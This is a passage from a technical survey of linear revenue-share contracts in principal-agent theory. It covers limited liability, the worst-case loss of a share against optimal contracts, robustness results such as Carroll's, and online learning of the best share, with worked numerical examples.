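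Budget balance is the name Tłuczek and colleagues give to their result that the share changes the total only by changing what the agents do. If the agents who accept the contract collect rewards adding up to S, and each of the k who accept bears a cost c, the total for that step is

(1 − α)S + αS − kc = S − kc.

Two agents who collect 3 and 5 at a cost of 1 each therefore create 6 at any share. The algebra also holds for a negative share or a share above 1, so budget balance does not determine who pays whom.

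Limited liability also does not protect the agent from losses. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* states that a linear contract guarantees the agent "non-negative utility with probability one". The paper defines his utility as his expected payment minus his cost, which he can keep non-negative if one of his actions costs nothing. But only his payment is non-negative with probability one, and it can be less than his cost. Under a share of 1/2, he spends 2 on action 3, and one time in six the reward is 1 and he receives only 0.5, so he is 1.5 worse off than if he had done nothing. In the version of the example where the only rewards are 0 and 7, he loses the full 2 one time in seven.

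*Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) describes limited liability as the agent never having to pay "out-of-pocket". This is accurate for payments to the principal, but the agent may also have monetary costs of its own. An agent that buys computing time from a language model provider must pay the bill even if the client rejects the result.

Repeating the job reduces this risk. At a share of 1/2, the agent gains 1.5 from a job with probability 5/6 and loses 1.5 otherwise. After ten independent jobs, he is behind only if at least six went badly, which has a probability of about 1 in 400. This calculation assumes a constant share. Guruganesh and colleagues give an example in which a principal who changes the share leaves a learning agent with close to nothing, even though every payment is non-negative.

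### Imitating a linear contract when losses are possible

Chassang explains why a contract that gives the endowment's fund manager a share of both gains and losses is worth imitating. Whatever strategy the manager follows, his expected total payment is non-negative exactly when the principal's expected net gain is non-negative. Only linear contracts with a share strictly between 0 and 1 have this property, so a contract that shares gains but not losses lacks it. Over many rounds, the principal can still come close to the incentives of a linear contract without ever charging the manager.

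Collina and colleagues avoid payments from agent to principal by keeping a running balance for each manager. In each of T rounds, the endowment chooses one of several managers or the index fund. If it chooses a manager, it adds 10% of his result relative to the index to his balance, so a negative result lowers the balance. After the last round, it pays each manager his balance if it is positive and forgives it if it is negative. A manager with results of +4, −6 and +3 million finishes with a balance of 100,000 and receives exactly what a linear contract would have given him. If the last result is −5 million instead, his balance is −700,000, which the endowment forgives.

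Forgiveness could bring back the incentive to gamble, because a manager deep in debt has little left to lose. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) derives the extreme case for an agent who receives a single payment at the end. Because that payment cannot be negative, neither can his expected wage at any earlier date. If his expected wage reaches zero, the final payment is certain to be zero, and the contract no longer gives him any reason to work.

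Collina and colleagues prevent large debts by having the endowment choose its managers with a learning algorithm that has low swap regret. This means that, in hindsight, the endowment could not have gained much by replacing every choice of one option with another. For example, it could have used the index fund in every round in which it chose a particular manager. The index fund's relative result is always zero, so if that manager had lost a lot overall, the endowment would have gained a lot from the replacement. Low swap regret therefore limits his expected debt to α times the regret, where α is his share.

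The proof then treats this as a limit on the average amount forgiven, which requires a slightly stronger condition. A manager benefits from forgiveness in every run that ends in debt, and runs that end in credit do not offset this benefit. The argument is complete if regret is low in nearly every run, as well as on average over the algorithm's random choices.

The algorithm must also be monotone, so that a better result in one round never reduces a manager's chance of being chosen later. Competition then makes the managers work at least as hard as they would under a guaranteed contract for all T rounds. Blum and Mansour's well-known algorithm has low swap regret but is not monotone, so Collina and colleagues adapt a newer one, TreeSwap, to a setting where the endowment sees only the results of the manager it chose. They prove that the endowment's average shortfall per round goes to zero as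 T grows, compared with giving the best single manager a linear contract for every round. This result assumes that the managers behave as they would in an equilibrium without forgiveness. Once debts are forgiven, that behaviour is only approximately an equilibrium, because a manager could gain a little by deviating.

The tab protects the managers from paying, but they have to wait until after the last round for their money, when the endowment may owe them a great deal, and trust it to pay. Collina and colleagues would prefer the endowment to pay positive balances immediately. This would require a monotone algorithm with low swap regret over every final stretch of rounds, and they knew of none.

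Chassang's earlier scheme for a single manager works without large deferred payments. The principal follows the manager's advice with only part of her money and invests the rest in a default portfolio. She pays him his share of a period's gain only if his total pay so far is no more than the same share of the total gains he has delivered, so after a loss he earns nothing until he has made up for it.

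This payment rule is not enough by itself, because a manager with no useful information might still take pointless risks in the hope of a lucky gain. The principal therefore adjusts the fraction of her money that he controls. Let E be the amount by which she has overpaid him and F the largest gain she has missed, over any stretch of periods up to now, by not following his advice in full. The fraction is

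λ = αF / (E + αF),

or 1 if both E and F are zero. If she has overpaid him and missed nothing, λ is zero and he controls none of her money. She continues to record what his advice would have earned, and as the missed gains accumulate, she returns some of the money to his control. With α = 0.2, an overpayment of 1 and missed gains of 5, he controls half.

Chassang proves that the overpayment after T periods is at most √T times the largest payment a linear contract could require in one period. After 10,000 periods, the limit is 100 times that payment, or 1% of it per period. The limit holds for every possible sequence of returns, not just on average.

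A small error in incentives can make a manager who is almost indifferent between working and idling switch, so the principal offers a slightly larger share than the one she is imitating. To imitate a share of 0.2, for example, she might offer 0.28. She then earns at least 90% of what the linear contract would have earned her, minus an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of periods. In *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material* (2013), Chassang extends the scheme to parties who discount future payments and to managers who are not fully rational.

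Payments that are never negative attract managers with no skill, who can earn a lot from luck alone over a long career. Chassang finds that keeping them out requires some liability, but any positive amount is enough. The principal charges an entry cost and then pays only for performance above a hurdle that rises with the size of the manager's bets.

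## What the principal gives up, and what she is insured against

In the running example, the best revenue share earns the principal 3, compared with 3.5 from the best contract of any kind. She gives up a seventh of the profit she could have earned, which many principals would accept for a simpler contract. But the example has only three actions with fairly similar rewards, and the loss can be much larger in other settings.

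### How large the loss can be

Dütting and colleagues divide the principal's payoff under the best contract without negative payments by her payoff under the best share. In the running example this ratio is 3.5/3, or about 1.17. They look for the largest possible ratio when only one feature of the setting is limited.

| Feature that is limited | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| the number of actions, n | n |
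| the range of expected rewards, from 1 to H | proportional to log H |
| the range of costs, from 1 to C | proportional to log C |
| the number of outcomes, if there are three or more | no limit |

Each of the first three rows holds regardless of the other features. A revenue share can therefore do very badly only if there are many actions and both their rewards and their costs differ enormously. According to Dütting and colleagues, few if any popular versions of the model have all three properties.

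### Why n actions cost at most a factor of n

The proof of the first row uses the threshold shares, the corners of the envelope. Number the actions on the envelope from 1 to N, and let Wᵢ = Rᵢ − cᵢ be the welfare of action i. Recall that at the threshold αᵢ the principal's payoff jumps by the whole increase in welfare, Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁. Her payoff before the jump was at least zero, so afterwards it is at least as large as the increase:

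(1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ ≥ Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁.

For the lowest action, the threshold is zero and her payoff is R₁, which is at least W₁. Adding up these inequalities makes all the intermediate welfares cancel, leaving

W_N ≤ (1 − α₁)R₁ + (1 − α₂)R₂ + … + (1 − α_N)R_N.

Each term on the right is her payoff at one corner, so it is at most the payoff from the best share. The sum is therefore at most N times that payoff.

The left-hand side is the highest welfare any action produces, because an agent who receives the whole reward (α = 1) chooses the action with the highest welfare. No contract can earn the principal more than that, since the agent will not accept an expected loss. So the best contract earns her at most N times as much as the best share, and N is at most n.

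In the running example, the highest welfare is 4 and the corners earn 0, 3 and 3, so the inequality is 4 ≤ 0 + 3 + 3. The first corner contributes nothing, so the argument shows only that the ratio is at most 2. The actual ratio is 1.17.

The second row of the table follows from grouping the terms of the same sum. Actions with expected rewards between 1 and 2 form one group, those between 2 and 4 the next, and so on. The sum then has one term per group, each at most twice what the principal earns at the group's lowest corner. With rewards between 1 and 1,000 there are ten groups, so the ratio is at most 20 even if the agent has a million actions.

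Grouping by cost takes more work, because actions with similar costs can have very different rewards. Dütting and colleagues show that either a group's rewards are all within a factor of four of each other, or the group contains an action that brings in at least half of its highest reward and that the agent will take for a share of at most 1/2. In the second case, the principal keeps at least a quarter of the group's highest reward. In both cases, the group contributes at most four times what the best share earns.

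### A setting where every corner earns the same

The factor n is not an artefact of the proof. Dütting and colleagues construct settings that come as close to it as one likes, and this is the version with three actions, each of which produces its reward with certainty:

| | reward R | cost c | welfare | threshold share | principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 8.1/9 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
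| Action 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 89.1/90 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |

The principal earns exactly 1 at every corner. An unrestricted contract can pay the agent 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing otherwise. The agent then breaks even by taking action 3, and the principal keeps 2.8.

With a share of 0.99 the agent also takes action 3, so welfare is again 2.8, but he receives 99 and his costs are 97.2. The principal has to leave him this profit of 1.8 because he could make the same from action 2, where 99% of the reward is 9.9 and the cost is 8.1. The bonus contract avoids this by paying nothing for a reward of 10.

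In the general construction, each reward is 1/ε times the one before, and action i costs Rᵢ − i + ε(i − 1). The table uses ε = 1/10. With n actions, the principal earns n − ε(n − 1) from the best contract and 1 from the best revenue share, so the ratio approaches n as ε shrinks. With three actions and ε = 1/100, the rewards are 1, 100 and 10,000, and the ratio is 2.98.

With ε = 1/2, the rewards double at each step, which shows that the logarithm in the second row is also necessary. For example, ten actions with rewards from 1 to 512 give a ratio of 5.5.

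These settings are unusual for a business because each action brings in many times the reward of the one before, yet extra costs take up nearly all of the increase. In the example, the most productive action has a profit margin of 2.8%. A principal whose agent works at such thin margins should not use a revenue share.

In the example each reward reveals the agent's action, which requires as many outcomes as actions. Dütting and colleagues show that three outcomes are enough. They replace each certain reward with a gamble between 0 and 100 that has the same average, so action 2, for instance, produces 100 one time in ten. Action 3 produces 101 instead of 100 with probability 0.01, and no other action can produce 101. The principal can pay 9,720 for a reward of 101 and nothing otherwise. The agent's expected payment for action 3 is then 97.2, which covers his cost, and the principal keeps 2.81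 on average. The best share earns her about 1.01. Actions can be added without adding outcomes, so having only three outcomes does not limit the ratio.

This comparison flatters the unrestricted contract, because the principal has to pay 96 times the reward she has just received, which limited liability allows.

### Would a less rigid contract do better?

A principal might give up strict proportionality but keep the main attraction of a revenue share, which is that the agent never gains by hiding an order. She would then choose among monotone contracts, in which the agent's payment never falls as the principal's reward rises.

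This solves the problem in the table above, since a bonus for a reward of 100 is monotone, but it does not help in every setting. Dütting and colleagues modify their construction by adding an action that always produces the highest reward, at a cost that uses up almost all of it. The principal wants the agent to take the action just below, and the best contract singles out that action by paying only for the second-highest reward. A monotone contract has to pay at least as much for the highest reward, which makes the added action more attractive to the agent. With n actions, the best contract can earn nearly n − 1 times as much as the best monotone one. In the worst case, monotone contracts are hardly better than revenue shares.

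### When a share loses nothing

If the project has only two outcomes, failure worth 0 and success worth r, the principal loses nothing by restricting herself to revenue shares. Klimm, Lippke and Warode (2026) give a short proof in *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids*, and they also checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

Suppose a contract pays t₀ for failure and t₁ for success, neither of them negative. An action with expected reward R succeeds with probability R/r, so its expected payment is t₀ + αR, where α = (t₁ − t₀)/r. The agent's expected payoff is t₀ + αR − c and the principal's is (1 − α)R − t₀.

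- If α is between 0 and 1, the fixed amount t₀ does not affect the agent's choice. A share of α leads to the same action and saves her t₀.
- If α is above 1, she earns at most zero, and a share of zero does at least as well.
- If α is negative, the agent loses money by succeeding, so he takes no action with a higher expected reward than the one that costs him nothing. A share of zero gets her at least that reward without any payment.

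The proof works only if failure is worth exactly zero. Dütting and colleagues state in their 2026 introduction that the optimal contract is linear whenever there are two outcomes, but the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 3 is an exception.

### An agent of unknown skill

So far the principal has known what each action costs the agent. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where she does not. Action i takes γᵢ units of effort, and each unit costs the agent an amount c that depends on his skill. Only he knows c, but she knows how it is distributed among the agents she might meet. If she is not limited to revenue shares, she can offer a menu of contracts and let each agent pick one.

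Uncertainty about the agent's cost usually helps a revenue share, even though a menu gives the principal more ways to profit than a single contract does. An agent who receives half of the reward acts like one with twice his cost who receives all of it. Suppose that costs start at zero and that low costs are at least as common as high ones. Then, for any x, at least half as many agents have costs below x/2 as below x. The half share therefore produces at least half of the expected reward that agents would produce if they received all of it. The principal keeps half of what the half share produces, so she earns at least a quarter of the highest possible welfare.

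Alon and colleagues prove this bound of a quarter relative to welfare, and a bound of a half relative to the best menu. If costs are uniformly distributed from zero up to a level at which the agent is not worth motivating, a share is exactly optimal. A menu has to leave skilled agents enough profit that they do not pose as unskilled ones, and for a uniform distribution this has the same effect on the principal as doubling every agent's cost. Agents paid a half share also act as if their costs had doubled, so they choose the same actions as under the best menu.

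Suppose that, in the example with rewards of 1, 10 and 100, the agent's costs are the earlier figures multiplied by a number c drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A half share now earns the principal about 25.7. Alon and colleagues' upper bound implies that no menu can earn her more than about 26.2. The difference of 0.5 is half of the reward of 1 that every agent can produce for free. The best contract now earns at most 1.02 times as much as the best share, compared with 2.8 times when she knew that c was exactly 1.

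The principal's loss depends on how widely costs vary among the agents worth hiring. If costs are uniform between 1 and 100 but only agents with costs very close to 1 can do anything profitable, the principal is in effect dealing with a single known agent, and the loss can be as bad as it is in that case. Alon and colleagues prove that the loss is still at most a factor of n for any distribution of costs, provided the agent's skill is his only private information. They cite work by Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti showing that if the agent's outcome probabilities are also private, the factor can grow in proportion to the number of possible types of agent, even if each type has only two actions.

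The best menu also has practical drawbacks. The number of different contracts it needs can grow with the number of actions, even with only two outcomes. In one example from Alon and colleagues, the principal earns less when the agent is likely to be more skilled.

### If the probabilities are wrong

In the running example, the bonus of 3 for a reward of 7 earns the principal 3.5 only if she has the probabilities right. Suppose she has the average rewards right, but both actions produce only 0 or 7, so that action 2 succeeds with probability 4/7 and action 3 with probability 6/7. Under the bonus of 3, action 2 gives the agent 3 × 4/7 − 1 ≈ 0.71 and action 3 gives him 3 × 6/7 − 2 ≈ 0.57. He takes action 2, and the principal keeps 4 − 12/7 ≈ 2.29. A share of one half still leads him to take action 3 and earns her 3.

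A much smaller error has almost the same effect. If action 2 produces a reward of 7 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, with its average still at 4, the agent prefers action 2 and the principal's payoff falls from 3.5 to 2.47. Raising the bonus to 3.3 would protect her against an error of up to three percentage points in that probability, but would lower her payoff to 3.25. To guarantee action 3 for any probabilities consistent with the averages, she would need a bonus of about 3.82, which would leave her with less than 3.

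Dütting and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose the principal knows the possible rewards, the lowest of which is zero, and the cost and average reward of every action, but not how likely each action is to produce each reward. She judges each contract by its worst result over all probabilities that fit the averages. The best revenue share then does at least as well as any contract that never requires the agent to pay her.

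The proof considers one unfavourable case, in which every action produces only the lowest reward, 0, or the highest one, with probabilities that give the right average. This is a success-or-failure project, so no contract earns more in it than the best share. Any contract's worst result is at most its result in this case. The best share earns the same amount here as under all other probabilities with these averages, so its worst result is at least as good as that of any other contract. (The published proof also constructs cases with a third, intermediate reward, but the success-or-failure result makes them unnecessary.)

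In the running example, the premium for this insurance is 0.5 (3.5 minus 3). If the principal is sure of the probabilities to within a percentage point or two, a slightly larger bonus is the better choice.

The principal is not insured against an action's average revenue differing from what she expected. If action 3 brings in 5.9 on average instead of 6, a share of one half no longer induces it, and she earns 2 instead of 3. She can protect herself against this by giving the agent a larger share. At 0.55 she would earn about 2.66.

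### If the agent has other options

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a more serious gap in the principal's knowledge. She knows some of the agent's actions, including their costs and outcome probabilities, but he may have others that she doesn't know about. She has no idea how likely these are, so she judges a contract by its worst result over every set of actions he might have.

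Even so, a revenue share guarantees the principal a minimum expected payoff. Carroll's example is a contract that pays the agent a third of the reward. Suppose that one of the known actions would give him an expected payoff of 400. He will choose an unknown action only if it gives him at least as much, so his expected pay will be at least 400 whatever he does. The principal keeps twice as much as he gets, so her expected payoff is at least 800.

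In general, if the best known action gives the agent V at a share of α, the principal is sure of V(1 − α)/α. For a known action with expected reward R and cost c, V is αR − c, and her guarantee is largest at

α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)².

In the running example, action 2 gives a guarantee of (2 − 1)² = 1 at a share of 1/2. Action 3 gives the best guarantee, (√6 − √2)² ≈ 1.07, at a share of about 0.58. The worst case at that share is an unknown action that costs the agent nothing and brings in about 2.54 on average.

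Carroll proves that no other contract gives a better guarantee if payments cannot be negative. He shows how to turn any contract into a share that is at least as good, for example the bonus of 3 for a reward of 7. Under this bonus, actions 2 and 3 both give the agent 0.5. The worst case is a free action that produces a reward of 7 one time in six and nothing otherwise. It also pays him 0.5 on average, and it leaves the principal with 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

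Plotting the payment against the reward gives the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3). Any action's average reward and average payment lie in the triangle between these points. The worst action for the principal lies on the triangle's upper edge, which runs from (0, 0) to (7, 3). This edge is itself a contract that pays the agent 3/7 of the reward. It pays at least as much as the bonus for every reward, so the agent's known actions are worth at least as much to him as before. The principal's payoff is now proportional to his pay, so his higher minimum pay raises her guarantee from 0.67 to 0.95. For other contracts the edge may start above zero, which means it includes a fixed salary, and the principal does better by dropping the salary.

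The table compares four contracts in the running example.

| Contract | Principal's payoff if she knows everything | Worst payoff if she knows only costs and averages | Worst payoff if the agent may have unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for a reward of 7 | 3.5 | 2.29 | 0.67 |
| share of 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| share of 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| share of 0.58 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

The shares of 1/4 and 1/2 earn the principal the same if she knows all of the agent's actions, but only 1/2 protects her against unknown ones. At a share of 1/4 the agent's payoff is zero, so he will switch to any new action that gives him a slightly positive payoff. The share with the best guarantee raises the guarantee by only 0.07 compared with 1/2, and earns her 0.46 less if there are no unknown actions. A principal who thinks her list of actions is probably complete would sensibly choose 1/2.

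### The earlier explanation

Economists had a theoretical explanation of linear pay long before these results. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) study a risk-averse agent who can adjust his effort at every moment in response to the results so far. The principal could base the agent's pay on the entire history of results, but the best scheme is a linear function of the final total alone.

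Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the use of linear contracts partly by the agent's many opportunities to exploit a more complicated scheme. For example, a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching an annual target can stop working once he has reached it or no longer can. A constant commission gives him the same reason to work every day of the year.

Carroll instead attributes the result to the fact that the best incentives from any moment onwards do not depend on the past. This holds because the agent's attitude to risk does not depend on how much he has already earned, and the task does not change. Edmans and Gabaix later obtained similarly tractable contracts without assuming the original risk attitudes, normally distributed noise or continuous time.

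The linear schemes of Holmstrom and Milgrom can include a fixed salary, and a bad enough result can leave the agent owing money, so they are not revenue shares in the strict sense. The 1987 model is therefore a reason to expect constant commission rates, but it does not justify leaving out the salary.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Few principals expect the worst case in Carroll's model, which in the running example is an agent who can produce 2.54 for nothing, even though the cheapest known way of producing 4 costs him 1. Carroll accepts that free production on this scale is unrealistic, but shows that a linear contract is still optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average reward, and this minimum rises at least in proportion to the reward.

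Carroll's result also holds if the principal considers only the possibility that the agent has one action she does not know about, as long as that action could be anything. It no longer applies if she is confident that any unknown action would closely resemble a known one.

Carroll doubts that people who write contracts maximise a worst case. He suggests that they cannot describe their situation precisely, so they settle for an arrangement that works reasonably well in any situation roughly like theirs. Revenue shares offer the best guarantee of this kind and require little information.

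Economists more commonly assume that the principal assigns probabilities to whatever she does not know and maximises her average payoff. Holmstrom and Milgrom suspected that no model of this kind could show effectively why linear rules are so robust. Alon and colleagues partly answer this doubt. Their principal assigns probabilities to the agent's skill, and a revenue share earns her close to what the best menu of contracts would, as long as the worthwhile agents differ enough. But she is uncertain about only a single number, and she still knows every action the agent could take.

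The known-averages result is less open to the criticism that it is too pessimistic, because it assumes no hidden actions and its bad cases are ordinary, such as projects that either succeed or fail.

A more technical objection is that a single share is not the principal's best choice even under the worst-case criterion. Carroll does not let the principal randomise over contracts. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that in the same model she can always do strictly better by drawing the share at random, unless the best share is zero. Randomising helps because the unknown action that does the most damage at one share does not do the most damage at another. It improves her guarantee only if the agent's unknown actions are fixed before she draws the share. If she fears that they will be the worst ones for whichever share she draws, she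 gains nothing by randomising.

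## A principal who must learn the best share

A principal who offers a contract only once has to guard against everything she does not know, but if she hires agents repeatedly, she can try different shares and see what each one earns her.

In *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) study a principal who knows what each outcome is worth to her but nothing about the agents' actions, their costs or the probabilities of the outcomes they lead to. In each of T rounds she announces a contract, a new agent chooses the action that is best for him, and she sees the outcome but not the action. The agents may differ in cost and skill, but the mix of agents stays the same.

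An agent who came back every round might work less at low shares to push up the principal's offers. *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design* (Zuo, 2024) shows that this costs her little extra if he values later income less than present income and both his costs and her payoff are smooth enough.

Let R(α) be the expected reward at share α, averaged over the agents she might meet, so that her average payoff is u(α) = (1 − α)R(α). If α* is the best share and she posts the shares α₁ to α_T, her regret is

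T·u(α*) − [u(α₁) + … + u(α_T)].

In the running example, a share of 1/2 earns her 3 per round and a share of 0.4 earns 2.4. If she posts 0.4 for 100 rounds and 1/2 from then on, her regret is 100 × 0.6 = 60, however long she continues. She wants her regret to grow more slowly than T, so that her average regret per round shrinks to zero. Researchers scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so her regret can never exceed T.

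### A grid of shares

The simplest method is to choose K evenly spaced shares, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1, and treat the choice among them as a bandit problem, in which each share is like a slot machine with an unknown average payout. The principal loses money while trying poor shares, and also because the best share may lie between two of the K chosen.

First, the best share α* may not be on the grid. Let α̂ be the next grid share above it, which is at most 1/K higher. Each agent's expected reward never falls as the share rises, so the average over agents doesn't either, and

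(1 − α̂)R(α̂) ≥ (1 − α* − 1/K)R(α*) ≥ u(α*) − 1/K.

The last step holds because R(α*) is at most 1. She therefore loses at most 1/K per round by using the grid, or T/K in total.

The argument works only if the principal rounds the share up to the grid. Her payoff has a saw-tooth shape, so rounding down can put the share just below a threshold, where the agent no longer takes the better action.

Second, she has to find the best grid share from random outcomes. Even if she divided all T rounds equally among the K shares, her estimate of each share's payoff would have an error of order √(K/T). She cannot reliably distinguish shares whose payoffs differ by less than this, so she may choose the wrong one and lose that much in every round, or √(KT) in total. Zhu and colleagues use a standard algorithm that keeps the total loss to this order, apart from a logarithmic factor. It adds an allowance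 to each share's average payoff so far and always plays the share with the highest sum. The allowance is larger for shares she has tried less often, so an unlucky start does not rule a share out.

Her total loss is of order T/K + √(KT). Both terms equal T^(2/3) when K = T^(1/3). For a million rounds, this means 100 shares spaced 0.01 apart and a loss of order 10,000. With the constants and logarithms included, Zhu and colleagues prove that her loss is at most 2T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3), which is about 48,000, or just under 5% of the most she could lose. This bound does not depend on the number of outcomes or actions.

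### How hard the worst case is

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the order T^(2/3) in every setting, even if all agents are identical and there are only two outcomes. The hard settings resemble the earlier one where every corner of the envelope earned the principal the same. They have K corners that would be equally good, except that one action's cost is slightly lower, so its corner earns about 1/K more than the others. The principal needs about K² rounds at a corner to detect this difference, and so about K³ rounds to check them all. If T is about K³, she runs out of rounds before she can be confident which corner is best, and loses 1/K in most of them.

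This requires about T^(1/3) actions, or 100 for a million rounds. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards*, show that with n actions and identical agents the principal can achieve regret of order √(nT), or about 1,700 for three actions and a million rounds. The two rates are equal when n = T^(1/3). Their algorithm first looks for large jumps in the average reward and uses them to discard shares that cannot be the best. It then halves the size of jump it looks for, without ever spending rounds on locating jumps too small to matter.

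The remaining loss comes mostly from noise. *Optimal No-Regret Learning for One-Sided Lipschitz Functions* (Duetting, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2023) studies functions that, like the saw-tooth, can jump up but never fall faster than a fixed rate as the share rises. It shows that the principal can learn the best share with total regret of order log log T, which barely grows with T. As Bacchiocchi and colleagues point out, this assumes that she sees her expected payoff each round, not just one random outcome.

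The case of a single threshold shows how the loss can be so small. Suppose she knows that the threshold lies in an interval of width Δ. She starts at the top and lowers the share in steps of Δ² until the agent stops working. Each step at which the agent still works costs her at most Δ, and there are at most 1/Δ of them, so their total cost is at most 1. The step at which the agent stops costs at most 1 more and leaves her with an interval of width Δ². If she starts with a width of 1/2, repeating this five times narrows the interval to less than a billionth, at a total cost of at most 10.

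### Shares as prices

Zuo shows that when the only outcomes are success and failure, learning a share is the same problem as learning a price. A shop that charges p sells to a customer with probability D(p) and earns p·D(p) on average. A principal who keeps 1 − α of each success earns 1 − α times the agent's probability of success on average. The kept share corresponds to the price and the probability of success to demand, because keeping more makes success less likely, just as charging more makes a sale less likely. The shop and the principal also both observe a yes-or-no result, which is whether the customer buys or whether the agent succeeds.

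Results about prices therefore carry over to shares. If the principal's payoff is a smooth curve with a single rounded peak, she can achieve regret of order √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. Near such a peak, a share that is off by 0.01 lowers her payoff by only about 0.0001, up to a constant factor. But the payoff is smooth only if the agent can vary his effort continuously, as a salesperson can vary his hours, or if there are many different agents whose thresholds are spread out. With a single agent who chooses among three suppliers, the payoff curve is a saw-tooth. Zuo argues that continuous effort, the usual assumption in economics, suits learning problems better than a finite list of actions.

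### A separate payment for every outcome

Learning is much slower if the principal sets a separate payment, between 0 and 1, for each of m outcomes. Zhu and colleagues state that her worst-case regret over T rounds is then at least of order T^(1−1/(m+2)). Ignoring constants, this is about 316,000 for a million rounds and ten outcomes, compared with 10,000 for a revenue share.

The figure of 316,000 is slightly too high. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, give a method with regret of order T^(m/(m+1)), or about 285,000, and prove that no method has a better exponent. They attribute the discrepancy to the earlier proof, which leaves one outcome out of its count. That proof also has a gap when there are more than two outcomes, because it lowers the cost of one action and assumes that the saving offsets the agent's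 loss on each payment separately. In fact the losses add up, and he receives the saving only once. The older formula still appears in the 2026 introduction by Dütting and colleagues. The correction does not change the main finding, as the table shows.

| Contract | Order of regret | Regret after a million rounds | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, any number of outcomes | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 10⁶ |
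| Separate payments, 2 outcomes | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 10⁶ |
| Separate payments, 3 outcomes | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| Separate payments, 5 outcomes | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| Separate payments, 10 outcomes | T^(10/11) | 285,000 | 10²² |

These figures leave out logarithms and constants, and the constants may grow with m.

The difference comes from the shape of her payoff. Dütting and colleagues explain that a share always has a "safe" direction, because overshooting the best share by ε costs her at most ε. With separate payments, paying more can make the agent switch to an action that earns her less. In the running example, a bonus of 3 for a reward of 7 induces action 3 and earns her 3.5. If she also pays 0.1 for a reward of 1, the agent gets 0.55 from action 2 and about 0.52 from action 3, so he switches to action 2 and she earns 2.45.

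Even so, the principal can safely change any contract in one way, by giving the agent a fraction λ of what she currently keeps from each outcome. Since nothing else about his pay changes, he will switch only to an action that would have earned her at least as much on average under the old contract. Her payoff therefore falls by at most a fraction λ. Under the bonus contract, she keeps 1 from a reward of 1 and 4 from a reward of 7. With λ = 0.1, the payments become 0.1 and 3.4, the agent stays with action 3, and she earns 3.15, which is 90% of her previous 3.5.

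When the principal applies this rule to a revenue share, she gets a larger revenue share. The safe direction therefore runs along the line of linear contracts, and a grid on that line is enough. An ordinary grid over ten payments usually has no point in the safe direction from the best contract.

Ai and colleagues get around this by building their grid on the sum of the differences between payments and the probabilities of the outcomes those payments lead to. Contracts that are close on this scale earn similar profits, even where the agent switches actions. Only the m − 1 differences between payments affect his choice, so a grid with K steps in each dimension has about K^(m−1) points. The earlier sum becomes T/K + √(K^(m−1)T), and the best K is T^(1/(m+1)). For a million rounds and ten outcomes, K is only about 3.5, but the grid still has some 81,000 points, so the principal can try each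 one about twelve times.

Comparing the two rates favours shares, because each rate measures regret against the best contract of its own kind. In the running example, scaled so that the largest reward is 1, the best share earns 0.07 less per round than the best contract, and a principal who uses only shares can never close this gap. With ten outcomes and the same gap, the average regret per round from learning general contracts falls below 0.07 only after about four trillion rounds. With three outcomes this takes about 38,000 rounds, and the constants omitted from the rates could easily determine which method is better.

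### If she has records of past agents

The slow rates come from not knowing what each action does, not from differences between agents. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, consider a principal who has full records of a random sample of agents, including every action's cost and outcome probabilities. She needs a sample of order log(1/δ)/ε² to come within ε of the best share with probability 1 − δ, and of order (m + log(1/δ))/ε² for general payments between 0 and 1. With ten outcomes, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is roughly 30,000 agents for a share and 130,000 for general payments, again ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. General payments therefore need about four times as many agents as a share, whereas learning from outcomes alone took 10²² rounds for general payments and a million for a share.

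The proof uses the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible a class of contracts is. Suppose the principal has a target payoff for each of k agents, and each contract hits some targets and misses others. The pseudo-dimension is the largest k for which some choice of agents and targets lets her produce every pattern of hits and misses by changing only the contract. If each agent has n actions, her payoff from one agent has at most n teeth as the share rises. It can drop through the target at most once on each tooth and jump back above it at most once between teeth, so it switches between hit and miss at most 2n − 1 times. Across k agents, shares can therefore produce at most k(2n − 1) + 1 patterns, and this must be at least 2ᵏ for her to produce them all. With 1,000 actions, k is at most 14.

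In general the pseudo-dimension grows like log n. Feldman notes that it actually depends on the number of threshold shares. This helps when an agent can combine actions, because there may be far fewer thresholds than combinations.

Dütting and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough if payments have no upper limit. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, construct settings in which capping every payment at the largest reward costs the principal nearly half of that reward.

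### When general contracts are easier to learn

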